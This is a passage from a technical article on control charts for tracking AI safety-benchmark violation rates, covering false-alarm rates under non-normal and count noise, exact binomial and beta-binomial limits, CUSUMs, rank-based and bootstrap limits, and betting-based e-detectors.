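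A very small λ can make the EWMA slow to react to a sudden change, a problem quality engineers call inertia. Suppose the EWMA has drifted down to just above its lower limit when the model suddenly gets worse. With λ = 0.05, the next score would have to be more than 15 standard deviations above the mean to raise an immediate alarm. On the 400-prompt benchmark, a checkpoint with 50 violations instead of the usual 8 would not raise one. Even if the EWMA started at the baseline mean, 30 violations would not be enough.

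The usual remedy is to add a plain chart for large jumps, but that brings back the false alarms caused by non-normal noise. A wider limit on the plain chart is a reasonable compromise, since that chart only has to catch jumps the EWMA would miss. With the upper limit at four standard deviations, 0.17% of scores cause a false alarm under Laplace noise and 0.67% under exponential noise. On the benchmark, that limit would be 19.2 violations, still far below 30.

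### Does normality matter?

Quality engineers have argued for decades about whether data must be normally distributed before they can be charted. Wheeler calls that idea erroneous and says people who routinely check for normality have "leptokurtophobia", after the statistical term for heavy-tailed distributions. Balestracci (2011), in *Four Control Chart Myths from Foolish Experts*, advises leaving any seminar whose teacher mentions the normal distribution twice within 30 seconds. Both appeal to Shewhart, who, according to Wheeler's 2015 article in Quality Digest, considered limits based on exact probabilities but settled on three standard deviations as a generic rule.

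Shewhart relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most 1/9 of scores, or 11%, can lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. If a share *f* of scores lies that far out, those scores account for at least 9*f* of the total variance, so 9*f* can't exceed 1. For distributions with a single peak, a sharper inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9, which gives 4.9%. Schoonhoven and Does attribute the corresponding figures of 11% and 5% to Shewhart's 1931 book.

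These bounds guarantee very little. A false-alarm rate of 11% means an ARL of 9, and 4.9% means an ARL of 20. If a developer tested a checkpoint every week, the single-peak bound would allow a false alarm every five months on average. The bounds hold only if the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation, and they don't cover run rules.

Wheeler's stronger argument is that common distributions are far from the worst case. Baudin (2024), in *Process Control and Gaussians*, quotes him as finding that three-sigma limits cover 98% to 100% of the area under six curves, which means a false alarm rate of at most 2%. The statistics software company JMP makes the same claim in *Probability Limits on Control Charts* and gives 98.2% coverage for the lognormal distribution. The calculated false alarm rates for Laplace, t and exponential noise are also within 2%, although the exponential rate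 exceeds 2% with moving-range limits. The rate for the ten-times contaminated noise is 2.3% even with the true standard deviation.

But 98% coverage can mean a false-alarm rate seven times the rate under normal noise. William Levinson, who worked with particle counts and chemical impurities in semiconductor manufacturing, has raised this objection in several comments on Quality Digest articles. In one, he writes that the false-alarm risk at the upper limit can easily be ten times the expected 0.135% when the data follow a gamma distribution, and that workers who keep chasing false alarms may lose confidence in the chart. His figure is right for strongly skewed data. Values from a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2, which is less skewed than the exponential, exceed the upper limit 1.4% of the time.

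Richard DeRoeck, another commenter, asks why anyone should worry about being misled 1% of the time. The answer depends on how many charts a developer runs. On one chart with weekly checkpoints and only an upper limit, exponential noise causes one false alarm a year, compared with one every 14 years under normal noise. A developer might reasonably accept that. With separate charts for 16 policy areas, exponential noise causes an expected 15 false alarms a year, compared with 1.1 under normal noise, and the number rises to 21 if the limits come from moving ranges. Each alarm might delay a release while someone reads transcripts.

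Baudin objects that Wheeler's argument leaves out how often alarms are true and the consequences of false ones. Suppose one checkpoint in fifty has a real regression of three standard deviations, which would raise the expected count on the 400-prompt benchmark from 8 to about 16. At the first checkpoint after the change, the upper limit detects half of these regressions under normal noise and 37% under exponential noise. About 12% of alarms would then be false under normal noise and 71% under exponential noise (calculated).

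Some of Wheeler's supporters reject the whole calculation. Neave (1997), in *There's nothing normal about SPC!*, argues that probability interpretations of control limits are meaningless in practice even for normal data, and that the conversion constants hardly depend on the distribution. The constant for moving ranges varies only modestly, from 1.00 for exponential noise to 1.15 for uniform noise. But the 11% error in the exponential case raises the false-alarm rate by about 40%, because so many scores lie just inside the correct limit. No real process follows a probability model exactly, but a developer still has to estimate how many alarms to expect, and any such estimate relies on a model or on a long record of past scores.

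The evidence also supports Wheeler's side when the noise is only mildly non-normal. In a comment on Balestracci's article, Rip Stauffer reports simulating individuals charts for 197 binomial distributions with 5,000 values each. Overall, 0.37% of points fell outside the three-sigma limits, close to the 0.27% expected under normal noise. Most of the false signals from the four Western Electric rules came from small samples with low rates, where binomial data are most skewed, so an average over all 197 distributions understates how often false alarms occur when violations are rare.

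Levinson proposes fitting a suitable distribution and setting the limit where only 0.135% of scores should exceed it. For exponential noise, that limit is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. False alarms fall to the intended level, but the chance of catching a three-standard-deviation regression at the first checkpoint drops from 37% to 2.7%. Schoonhoven and Does found a similar drop when they corrected their limits for the known shape of the noise. With exponential values averaged in groups of six, the chance of detecting a rise equal to one standard deviation of the individual values at the first average fell from 26% to 5.7%. Under heavy-tailed or strongly skewed noise, a high score is weaker evidence of a regression, and moving the limit can only trade false alarms for missed regressions.

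The remedy also requires knowing the tail of the distribution, which developers can't learn from a short baseline. They would need about 740 scores to expect one beyond the 0.135% point. Among baselines of 25 scores, 70% contain no score more than three standard deviations from the true mean if the noise is Laplace, and 93% contain none if it is normal. Most teams would therefore be assuming a distribution, and the false-alarm rate would depend on their choice.

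Transforming the scores, for example by taking logarithms or square roots, is another common way to make skewed data look normal. Wheeler, replying to Levinson under Balestracci's article, calls it "a fancy way of lying with statistics". Khakifirooz, Tercero-Gómez and Woodall (2021), in *The role of the normal distribution in statistical process monitoring*, also advise against it in most cases. They argue that a transformation can hide outliers that engineers should examine, and that nobody should apply one before establishing that the process is stable. However, Woodall says in an interview published by JMP that the effect of non-normality on false alarms depends on its degree and on the sample size.

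The warning about stability applies especially to safety scores, because a baseline can look non-normal when something changed while the developer was collecting it. If one judge labelled the first twelve runs and a stricter judge labelled the next thirteen, a histogram of all 25 scores may have two peaks or a long upper tail. Fitting a distribution to those scores would treat the change of judge as ordinary noise. Plotting them in time order would show the shift, and the developer could then rescore the saved answers from the first twelve runs with the stricter judge.

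## What happens when violations are rare and the score is a count?

A violation rate comes from counting, so its noise would not be normal even if every answer were independent and the judge never changed. This hardly matters when hundreds of violations are expected, but when only a few are expected, the count has a long upper tail and moves in whole steps, so the three-sigma limit no longer gives the nominal false-alarm probability of 0.135%.

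### The p-chart's actual false-alarm rate

The next table applies the usual p-chart limit to three benchmarks. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution and assume that the developer knows the true rate.

| Benchmark | Expected count | Limit | Alarm at | False-alarm probability | In-control ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 2% | 8 | 16.4 | 17 | 0.34% | 297 |
| 200 prompts, 1% | 2 | 6.2 | 7 | 0.43% | 233 |
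| 100 prompts, 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.4% | 71 |

The third row is easy to check by hand. All 100 answers are safe with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 60.6%. The probability of exactly one violation is 30.4% and of exactly two is 7.6%. That leaves 1.4% for three or more, which is ten times the nominal rate.

Skew explains why all three false-alarm rates are too high, but the rates also depend on the fact that violations come in whole numbers. On the 100-prompt benchmark, a baseline rate of 0.60% puts the limit at 2.9 violations, so three raise an alarm, and 2.3% of runs from an unchanged model have at least that many. A baseline rate of 0.65% puts the limit at 3.1, so it takes four violations to raise an alarm, and the false-alarm probability drops to 0.4%.

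Because counts change in whole steps, the false-alarm rate is irregular even when violations are more common. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) gives theoretical in-control average run lengths (ARLs) for ordinary p-charts with upper and lower limits and a 5% defect rate. The ARLs are 234, 278, 423, 366 and 279 for samples of 100, 150, 225, 300 and 350 items.

The lower limits for the three benchmarks are −0.4, −2.2 and −1.6 violations. A count cannot be negative, so an improvement can never raise an alarm. The lower limit is positive only when a benchmark has more than 9(1 − *p*)/*p* prompts, where *p* is the violation rate. This threshold is 441 prompts at a rate of 2%, 891 at 1% and 1,791 at 0.5%.

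On the 400-prompt benchmark, the negative lower limit means the chart can't flag a run with no violations. An unchanged model would produce such a run only 0.03% of the time, so it is strong evidence that the model improved or that the harness recorded failed answers as safe. On the 100-prompt benchmark, an unchanged model would produce no violations in 61% of runs, so no rule based on a single run could detect an improvement.

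### Setting the alarm from exact probabilities

The developer can skip the standard deviation and choose the alarm count directly from the binomial distribution. Early quality engineers needed graphs and tables for this, but as *A Note On the Use of Fiducial Limits for Control Charts* (2012) points out, statistics software now makes it trivial.

In the running example, an unchanged model gives 18 or more violations in 0.14% of runs, so raising the alarm threshold from 17 to 18 nearly restores the nominal rate. The ARL rises from 297 to 709, but the chance of catching a doubled violation rate at the first checkpoint falls from 43% to 34%.

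The developer can meet a chosen rate only approximately, because no count lies between 17 and 18. Someone who insists on at most 0.135% has to set the alarm at 19, where the probability is 0.056%, less than half of what was allowed. The gaps are wider when violations are rarer:

| Alarm at (100 prompts, 0.5%) | False-alarm probability | In-control ARL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 11 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 71 |
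| 4 | 0.17% | about 600 |
| 5 | 0.016% | about 6,300 |

No fixed alarm threshold gives an ARL of exactly 200 on this benchmark. A developer could get one by raising an alarm on every run with four or more violations and on a random 27% of runs with exactly three, which gives a false alarm rate of 0.5%. But few teams would accept a release decision that depends on a random draw. Using more prompts is the better solution, because when counts are larger, moving the threshold by one violation changes the false alarm rate less.

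### A baseline with no violations

Suppose the baseline for the 100-prompt benchmark consists of five runs and the true violation rate is 0.5%. The 500 answers have an 8% chance of containing no violations, in which case the estimated rate, the estimated standard deviation and the limit are all zero. Every later run with at least one violation then raises an alarm, which happens in 39% of runs from an unchanged model. The exact method fails as well, because a binomial distribution with a rate of zero makes any violation impossible.

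Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe the same failure in the error bars of language-model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual 95% interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Evaluators calculate the standard error from the score itself, so the interval has zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

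To measure how well intervals work in less extreme cases, the three researchers simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%.

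That average includes few accuracies near 0 or 1, where the intervals perform worst. For a true violation rate of 2%, the calculated coverage is 87% with 100 prompts and still only 90% with 400. In almost all the misses, the whole interval is below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. The paper's full title warns against normal-theory intervals with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for safety scores the expected number of violations matters more than the number of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues say they don't want to imply that the theorem is always reliable above a fixed sample size.

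Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of from the score. At a violation rate of 2%, its calculated coverage is 95% with either 100 or 400 prompts. The Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After *v* violations and *s* safe answers, its distribution for the rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *v* and 1 + *s*. Software also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

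The Bayesian method also works when the baseline contains no violations. A model with a true violation rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of producing none in 500 prompts, so a count of zero doesn't show that the rate is zero. Averaging the binomial distribution over the rates that are plausible given the baseline yields a 0.45% chance of three or more violations in the next 100 prompts and a 0.07% chance of four or more. The developer can therefore set the alarm at four violations, which would also be a sensible threshold if the rate were known to be 0.5%.

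Treating all rates as equally likely has the same effect as adding one violation and one safe answer to the data. With 8 violations in 400 prompts, this raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.2%. With none in 100, it raises the estimate from 0% to about 1%, which may be too high for a model that rarely fails. When Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies from a narrower range than their method assumed, the intervals were too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew.

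### When the binomial variance is wrong

Exact binomial limits are correct only if the counts follow a binomial distribution. *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions* (2018) warns that misjudging the spread can either cause many false alarms or hide real changes. Each of the two earlier variance examples leads to one of these errors.

On the fixed set with 20 vulnerable prompts, an alarm set at 17 or more violations goes off in only 0.005% of reruns of an unchanged model. But if those prompts all become twice as likely to fail, the alarm has a 41% chance of catching the change at the first checkpoint. An alarm set at 15, based on the correct standard deviation of 2.19, has an 80% chance of catching it and a false-alarm probability of 0.16%.

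With the shared shift of 0.5 percentage points, the normal approximation gave a false-alarm probability of 0.7%, or about one in 140 runs, but the true probability is probably higher because the counts are skewed. The beta-binomial distribution, a common model for such counts, draws each run's violation rate from a beta distribution and treats the count as binomial at that rate. With a mean rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, this model gives a false-alarm probability of 1.6%, or one every 64 checkpoints.

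The variance of a beta-binomial count is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same run. It is the same expression as for prompts built from templates, with the whole run as one group. In this example ρ is only 0.0013, too small to notice in any pair of answers, yet over 400 prompts it raises the variance by half.

To set beta-binomial limits, the developer estimates the mean and ρ from repeated runs, then picks the alarm count from the tail of the distribution. Here an alarm at 21 has a false-alarm probability of 0.16%. It has about a 15% chance of catching a doubled violation rate at the first checkpoint, compared with 34% for the alarm at 18 when there is no shared shift. The developer can recover that sensitivity only by reducing the shift, for example by keeping the judge fixed.

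A Korean paper, *베타-이항모형을 이용한 과산포 공정용 p 관리도의 개발*, develops a chart of this kind and concludes that it is more useful than the p-chart, the individuals chart and Laney's chart, a modified p-chart. Bowyer and colleagues used the beta-binomial distribution for questions that come in related groups, and of the methods they tried, only this one gave the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors gave too little coverage when there were few questions. The beta-binomial distribution can only add variance, so it can't narrow limits that are too wide, as in the example with 20 unstable prompts.

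### Laney's chart

The statistician David Laney proposed a correction that works in both directions. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, starts from Wheeler's question, "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?" The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the average rate from each baseline rate and divide by the binomial standard error for that run's number of prompts.
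2. Take the average difference between successive standardised scores and divide by 1.128, as on an individuals chart. The result, σ_z, is about 1 if the noise is binomial, above 1 if there is extra variation and below 1 if there is less.
3. Multiply the distance from the average rate to each p-chart limit by σ_z.

For the eight baseline counts used earlier, σ_z is 3.55/2.8 = 1.27, and the upper limit is 18.6 violations, the same as on the individuals chart. Laney notes that the two charts always agree when every sample has the same size, so his method adds nothing on a benchmark with a fixed number of prompts. It is meant for series with varying sample sizes.

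The correction is most needed when samples are large. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* describes a circuit-board factory that inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. On a p-chart, 23 of 25 daily defect rates fell outside the limits, but engineers found no cause to fix.

The extra estimate in Laney's chart requires more baseline data. In the same paper's simulations, with 300 items per sample and a 5% defect rate, the p-chart needed about 1,000 baseline samples before its true ARL varied little from one baseline to another, and Laney's chart needed about 5,000. When the underlying rate varied between samples, the p-chart gave too many false alarms, while Laney's limits were sometimes too wide.

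Multiplying by σ_z also gives the wrong limits when sample sizes differ a lot, because adding prompts shrinks only the binomial part of the variance. Suppose a developer estimates σ_z = 1.23 from 400-prompt runs with a shared shift of 0.5 points, then tests a checkpoint on 4,000 prompts. Laney's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.27 points, but the true value is 0.55. The three-sigma limit is only 1.5 true standard deviations above the mean, so the false-alarm probability is about 7%. On 100 prompts, the same σ_z makes the limit too wide.

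*Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (Goedhart and Woodall, 2021) proposes a method for series in which both the in-control rate and the sample size vary. A developer can apply the basic idea by estimating the variance of the shared shift and adding it to each run's binomial variance.

On a fixed benchmark, the simplest remedy is to replace the binomial spread with the spread measured from reruns on different dates. This works whether the true spread is smaller or larger than the binomial value, but it doesn't remove the skew. With the shared shift, the correct standard deviation of 3.44 puts the three-sigma limit at 18.3 violations, and an alarm at 19 or more still has a false-alarm probability of 0.5% under the beta-binomial model. If reruns vary clearly more than binomial sampling would produce and the expected count is small, the developer should use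 beta-binomial limits.

### Charts made for rare events

When a run contains few violations, a single count provides little evidence, so the chart has to combine counts from several runs. The binomial CUSUM does this with the same running total as an ordinary CUSUM, but its reference value comes from the binomial distribution.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%. A violation is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one doubles the evidence for a rise. A safe answer is 0.5% less likely at the higher rate, so each one reduces the evidence by 0.5%, and about 138 safe answers cancel one violation. For rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the break-even number of violations per prompt is

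*k* = ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)] / ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))],

which is 0.0072 here. After each run of 100 prompts, the developer therefore adds the number of violations minus 0.72 to the total.

If the developer updates the total after every answer, the chart is called a Bernoulli CUSUM. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) identifies surgery as the chart's first major field application, where Steiner and colleagues used it to detect changes in a surgeon's mortality rate. A thesis, *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, proposes it for rare health events such as birth defects. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* provides tables of precalculated settings for in-control rates from 4% down to 0.1%.

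Another approach is to plot the number of prompts from one violation to the next. At a violation rate of 0.5%, the average gap is 200 prompts, and a regression shortens the gaps. The chart can also detect improvements. An unchanged model has only a 0.135% chance of answering 1,318 prompts in a row safely, so about 13 consecutive runs of 100 prompts with no violations would signal an improvement.

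One short gap is poor evidence of a regression, though. Even if the chart raises an alarm only when two successive prompts produce violations, an unchanged model causes a false alarm every 40,000 prompts on average, and a model with a rate of 1% takes 10,000 prompts to detect. Adding up several gaps is better, for example by counting how many prompts it takes to collect five violations.

One can also run a CUSUM, called a geometric CUSUM, on the gaps between violations. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, shows that with matching settings and starting values, this chart signals at the same item as the Bernoulli CUSUM. Several researchers have reported that the geometric CUSUM detects regressions faster, but this apparent advantage arises because a geometric CUSUM that starts at zero corresponds to a Bernoulli CUSUM with a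 small head start. In the paper's example, designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, this head start shortens the in-control ARL only from 29,249 items to 29,149.

Gap charts suit a stream of new prompts better than a fixed benchmark. If the prompts always run in the same order, the gaps between violations mostly reflect where the prompts likely to cause them are in the list. Shuffling the order for each run helps, but a gap can still begin with one checkpoint and end with another. The binomial CUSUM uses only the total number of violations in each run, so the order doesn't matter.

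Both methods also need a good estimate of the baseline rate, which takes many prompts to get when violations are rare. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* includes the case of a constant failure rate. In that case, with 30 baseline gaps between violations and an intended average run length (ARL) of 370, one simulated chart in twenty had a true ARL of about 102 or less. At a violation rate of 0.5%, collecting 30 gaps takes about 6,000 prompts.

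### What it costs to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%

Charts that update at different times are easier to compare by counting prompts than by counting checkpoints. The figures below are averages, calculated assuming that answers are independent and the baseline rate is known.

| Chart | Prompts between false alarms | Prompts to detect a rise to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts per run, alarm at 3 | 7,100 | 1,260 |
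| 100 prompts per run, alarm at 4 | 60,000 | 5,400 |
| 1,000 prompts per run, alarm at 11 | 74,000 | 2,400 |
| Five violations within about 290 prompts | 60,000 | 2,900 |
| Bernoulli CUSUM | 60,000 | 1,850 |

With about 60,000 prompts between false alarms, the CUSUM needs a third as many prompts to signal as a plain chart with 100 prompts per run. A binomial CUSUM would need slightly more than 1,850 prompts, because it can signal only at the end of a run. Using larger runs with the plain chart removes most of the difference.

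Every chart in the table needs many prompts to detect the rise. A developer who tests 100 prompts a week would need more than four months, even with the CUSUM. With 1,000 prompts a week, the plain chart would take two to three weeks on average, and it would have a 42% chance of catching a regression that affected only one checkpoint.

To detect a decline on a fixed set of 100 prompts, the developer can get the 1,000 answers by running each prompt ten times, because the noise in the total is then no larger than the binomial formula predicts.

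## Which methods keep the false-alarm rate without assuming a distribution?

The false-alarm rates of three-sigma limits and run rules depend on the shape of the noise, and a few dozen scores are too few to estimate its tail. Statisticians have developed methods that don't require knowing the shape. Some use only the order of the scores, some resample past data to set the limits, and some treat monitoring as a series of bets that lose or break even on average unless the mean has risen. All need a longer baseline or more time to detect a regression, and they still make assumptions about how successive scores are related.

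### Ranks and short baselines

If the model hasn't changed and the scores are independent, every ordering of them is equally likely. With eight baseline scores, the next score has a 1/9 (11%) chance of being the highest of the nine, whether the noise is normal, exponential or anything else. A longer upper tail spreads the high scores further apart but doesn't change their order. Scores that are counts can tie, so the chance that a new count is strictly the highest is somewhat below 1/9.

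By the same argument, an alarm on any new score above all *m* baseline scores has a false-alarm probability of 1/(*m* + 1), so a short baseline makes false alarms more likely. No rule based only on the rank of one new score can have a lower nonzero probability without a random draw. With 25 baseline scores the probability is 3.8%, and matching the 0.135% of a three-sigma upper limit takes 740 baseline scores. False alarms also accumulate as more scores are compared with the same baseline. The chance that at least one of *n* new scores exceeds the whole baseline is *n*/(*m* + *n*), which is 71% for 20 checkpoints after a baseline of eight and 44% after a baseline of 25.

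Ranking several new scores together lowers the false-alarm rate. The chance that four new scores all rank above eight baseline scores is 1/495, or 0.2%. But the developer then has to wait for four checkpoints, and a real regression may not push all four scores above the baseline. The highest of the eight baseline counts used earlier was 13. If the violation rate doubles, a new count exceeds 13 with probability 73%, so four in a row exceed it only 28% of the time.

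Sign charts count how many scores fall above the baseline median. They need a baseline long enough to estimate that median reliably, as does the run-of-eight rule with a median centre line.

### Runs of high scores

Wu (2025), in *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns*, applies the ordering argument to the baseline to check whether it was stable. The method marks each score as high or low relative to a threshold. If nothing changed, every arrangement of a given number of high and low scores is equally likely. A shift in the mean tends to cluster the high scores. The chart therefore raises an alarm when the high scores form unusually few unbroken runs, or when some window of fixed length contains unusually many high scores.

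The eight baseline counts were 7, 11, 8, 4, 9, 13, 7 and 5. Three of them are high (9 or more), and they fall in two runs. Three high counts can be arranged among eight places in 56 ways, and only six of those put all three together, so the most clustered result has a 10.7% chance of occurring in random order. Moving the threshold can lower this to no less than 7.1%, so the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level with a baseline of eight, whatever happened while the developer was collecting it.

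With 20 scores, ten of them high, a rule that raises an alarm at three or fewer runs has a false-alarm probability of 3.5%, and one that raises an alarm at four or fewer has 18.5%. No rule of this kind has a rate between those two. Wu reaches intermediate rates by adding a random draw in borderline cases.

In simulations with 50 or 100 scores and a target rate of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate was between 0.39% and 0.59% for normal, exponential and heavy-tailed noise. Wu's charts detected shifts better than three existing rank-based or likelihood-based charts when the noise was heavy-tailed, but worse when it was exponential. The comparison probably overstates how well Wu's charts perform, because the threshold was set according to whether the shift came early, midway or late in the series, which someone checking a real baseline wouldn't know.

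The paper's worked example uses the average piston-ring diameters from 40 samples, the first 25 of which had passed the standard charts. The eight largest averages formed only four runs, which has a probability of 2.0% in a stable process. Five of the eight fell within six consecutive samples, which has a probability of 1.2%. Both results pointed to the last seven samples.

An earlier paper, *Distribution-Free Runs-Based Control Charts* (Wu, 2018), applies the same idea to ongoing monitoring. After each new score, the chart recalculates its limit so that the chance of a first alarm at that point is exactly *a*, given the number of high scores so far. The in-control average run length (ARL) is then 1/*a* for any distribution, and the method doesn't strictly need a baseline.

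The choice of threshold doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, but it has a large effect on detection. With 20 earlier scores and an in-control ARL of 200, a chart that counted scores above the old mean took 25 scores to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With the threshold three standard deviations above the old mean, it took 193, close to the average of 200 with no shift. If the chart misses a regression early on, the higher scores also become part of its baseline, and an alarm becomes less and less likely. The paper therefore recommends the chart for the early stage of a process or as a supplement to another chart.

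All these rates hold whatever the shape of the noise, but only if the scores are independent. If neighbouring checkpoints are similar, each score might fall on the same side of the threshold as the previous one 70% of the time instead of about half. For normal scores, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. The three-run rule's false-alarm probability for 20 scores then rises from 3.5% to 47% (calculated), which is too high for the chart to be useful.

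### Limits from resampled data

The bootstrap can set a chart's control limits without assuming normal noise. The developer simulates many series from an unchanged model by drawing baseline scores at random, with replacement, and calculates the chart's statistic on them. The control limit is the value that this statistic exceeds as often as the developer will tolerate false alarms.

For single scores, the bootstrap adds nothing to rank-based limits. A resampled score can't be higher than the highest baseline score, so with 25 scores and a target of 0.135%, the limit is the baseline maximum. The actual false-alarm rate is about 3.8%, or 28 times the target. The bootstrap is more useful for averages and EWMAs, because resampling can produce combinations of scores that didn't occur in the baseline.

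Wu and Apley (2026, a different Wu), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, apply the bootstrap to a harder problem. They monitor whether the relationship a predictive model has learned still holds. For each new observation, they calculate the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve its fit to that observation. These directions average zero over the training data. They track the average over new observations with an EWMA, and a lasting deviation from zero suggests that the relationship has changed.

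An earlier version of this chart, by Zhang, Bui and Apley, fitted the model on half of the training data and took the limit from the other half. Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes by nesting two bootstraps:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, and refit the model to it. About 37% of the observations are left out.
2. Draw simulated future observations from those left out, and run the chart on them.
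3. Repeat both steps many times, and set the limit for each point in time from all the simulated charts together.

Refitting the model accounts for estimation error, and the simulated observations account for noise in future data. But the left-out set is small, so its average differs from the true one by chance, which makes the simulated charts vary too much. With 2,000 observations and an EWMA weight of 0.01, the method's formula implies that the variance would be about 25% too high, so the method scales it down before setting the limit.

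In a simple example with 2,000 training observations and a target of 0.1% false alarms per observation, the nested bootstrap kept the false-alarm rate close to the target, while the split-sample limit gave a rate of more than 6%. In a second example, which used a neural network trained on 3,000 simulated oscillators, the split-sample rate was nearly 100 times the target when noise was low. The split-sample method was designed for much larger data sets, and Wu and Apley say it generally needs at least 10,000 observations to set a limit this strict.

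The method controls the false-alarm rate at each point in time, not the average run length (ARL), which would take too much computation. A rate of 0.1% per observation doesn't imply an ARL of 1,000, because false alarms can come in clusters. For example, an EWMA with a weight of 0.01 moves slowly, so once it is above its limit it tends to stay there. The method assumes independent observations from one distribution.

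Eight baseline runs of 400 prompts give a developer 3,200 answers, but eight runs may still be too few for a bootstrap. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so resampling individual answers just reproduces the binomial distribution, with its assumption that answers are independent. This removes any shift shared by a whole run. Resampling whole runs would preserve the shift, but the developer has only eight runs to draw from.

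### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The third approach relies on the mean and assumes almost nothing about the rest of the distribution. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each new score that the violation rate has risen. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler shouldn't expect to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

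For a score *x* between 0 and 1 and a baseline mean *p*₀, each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(*x* − *p*₀).

The stake λ must be fixed before the score is known, though it may depend on earlier scores. If the expected score, given everything seen so far, is *p*₀, the expected factor is exactly 1. Wealth must never become negative, so λ can't exceed 1/*p*₀ for a bet on a rise. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives the full range as −1/(1 − *p*₀) to 1/*p*₀, where negative values are bets on a fall.

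The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and, as long as nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when one stops. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For example, if α is 0.05 and the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 can't be more than 1/20, or 5%. The bound holds even if the developer checks after every score, stops early or continues for years.

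On the 400-prompt benchmark, *x* is the violation rate of a whole run, *p*₀ is 0.02 and the largest permitted stake is 50. A stake of 40 gives convenient numbers, because a run with *k* violations then multiplies wealth by (*k* + 2)/10. Suppose the betting begins at checkpoint 4 of the earlier series, when the violation rate rose from 2% to 3%:

| Checkpoint | Violations | Rate *x* | Factor 1 + 40(*x* − 0.02) | Wealth |
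|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.0300 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0250 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0325 | 1.5 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.0275 | 1.3 | 3.28 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.0350 | 1.6 | 5.24 |

Five high scores in a row have multiplied the wealth by five, still far short of 20. The last two counts, 13 and 12, raise it only to 11. On average, a lasting rise to 3% takes about 11 checkpoints to detect, and a rise to 4% takes about six (calculated). The bet is slow to detect a rise because the guarantee has to cover every distribution with a mean of 2%, including one in which most runs have no violations and a few have dozens.

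### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is much stricter than limiting the ARL. A chart with an in-control ARL of 370 will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas a betting test with a threshold of 20 has at least a 95% chance of never raising one. This strictness is a drawback in long-running monitoring, because a test that has lost small amounts over a hundred checkpoints has little wealth left to bet when a regression occurs.

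Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every checkpoint. One version of their e-detector adds up the wealth of all the bets. After each score, the new total is the latest factor times the sum of the old total and one, which is the new bet's stake. Another version keeps only the most successful bet, like a CUSUM.

In the adding version, each bet has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected total can't exceed the number of bets started. If the alarm comes when the total reaches *A*, then on average at least *A* bets have started by that point, so the in-control ARL is at least *A*. A developer who wants an ARL of at least 52 can set the threshold at 52 without running simulations or estimating the spread.

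With a stake of 40, the ten counts in the earlier series give a total of 2.7 after three checkpoints, 29.8 after eight, 46.3 after nine and 66.2 after ten, so the alarm comes at checkpoint 10. The ordinary CUSUM signalled at checkpoint 9, but its in-control ARL of 465 holds only under normal noise with a known standard deviation.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had poor results in the 2010–11 season. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. With the ARL set to at least 1,000 games, the e-detector detected an improvement in early 2015, some months after LeBron James rejoined the team.

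According to Saha and Ramdas, an e-detector with threshold *A* also limits the chance of a false alarm within *m* scores to *m*/*A*. A threshold of 400 therefore keeps that chance to at most 5% over 20 checkpoints.

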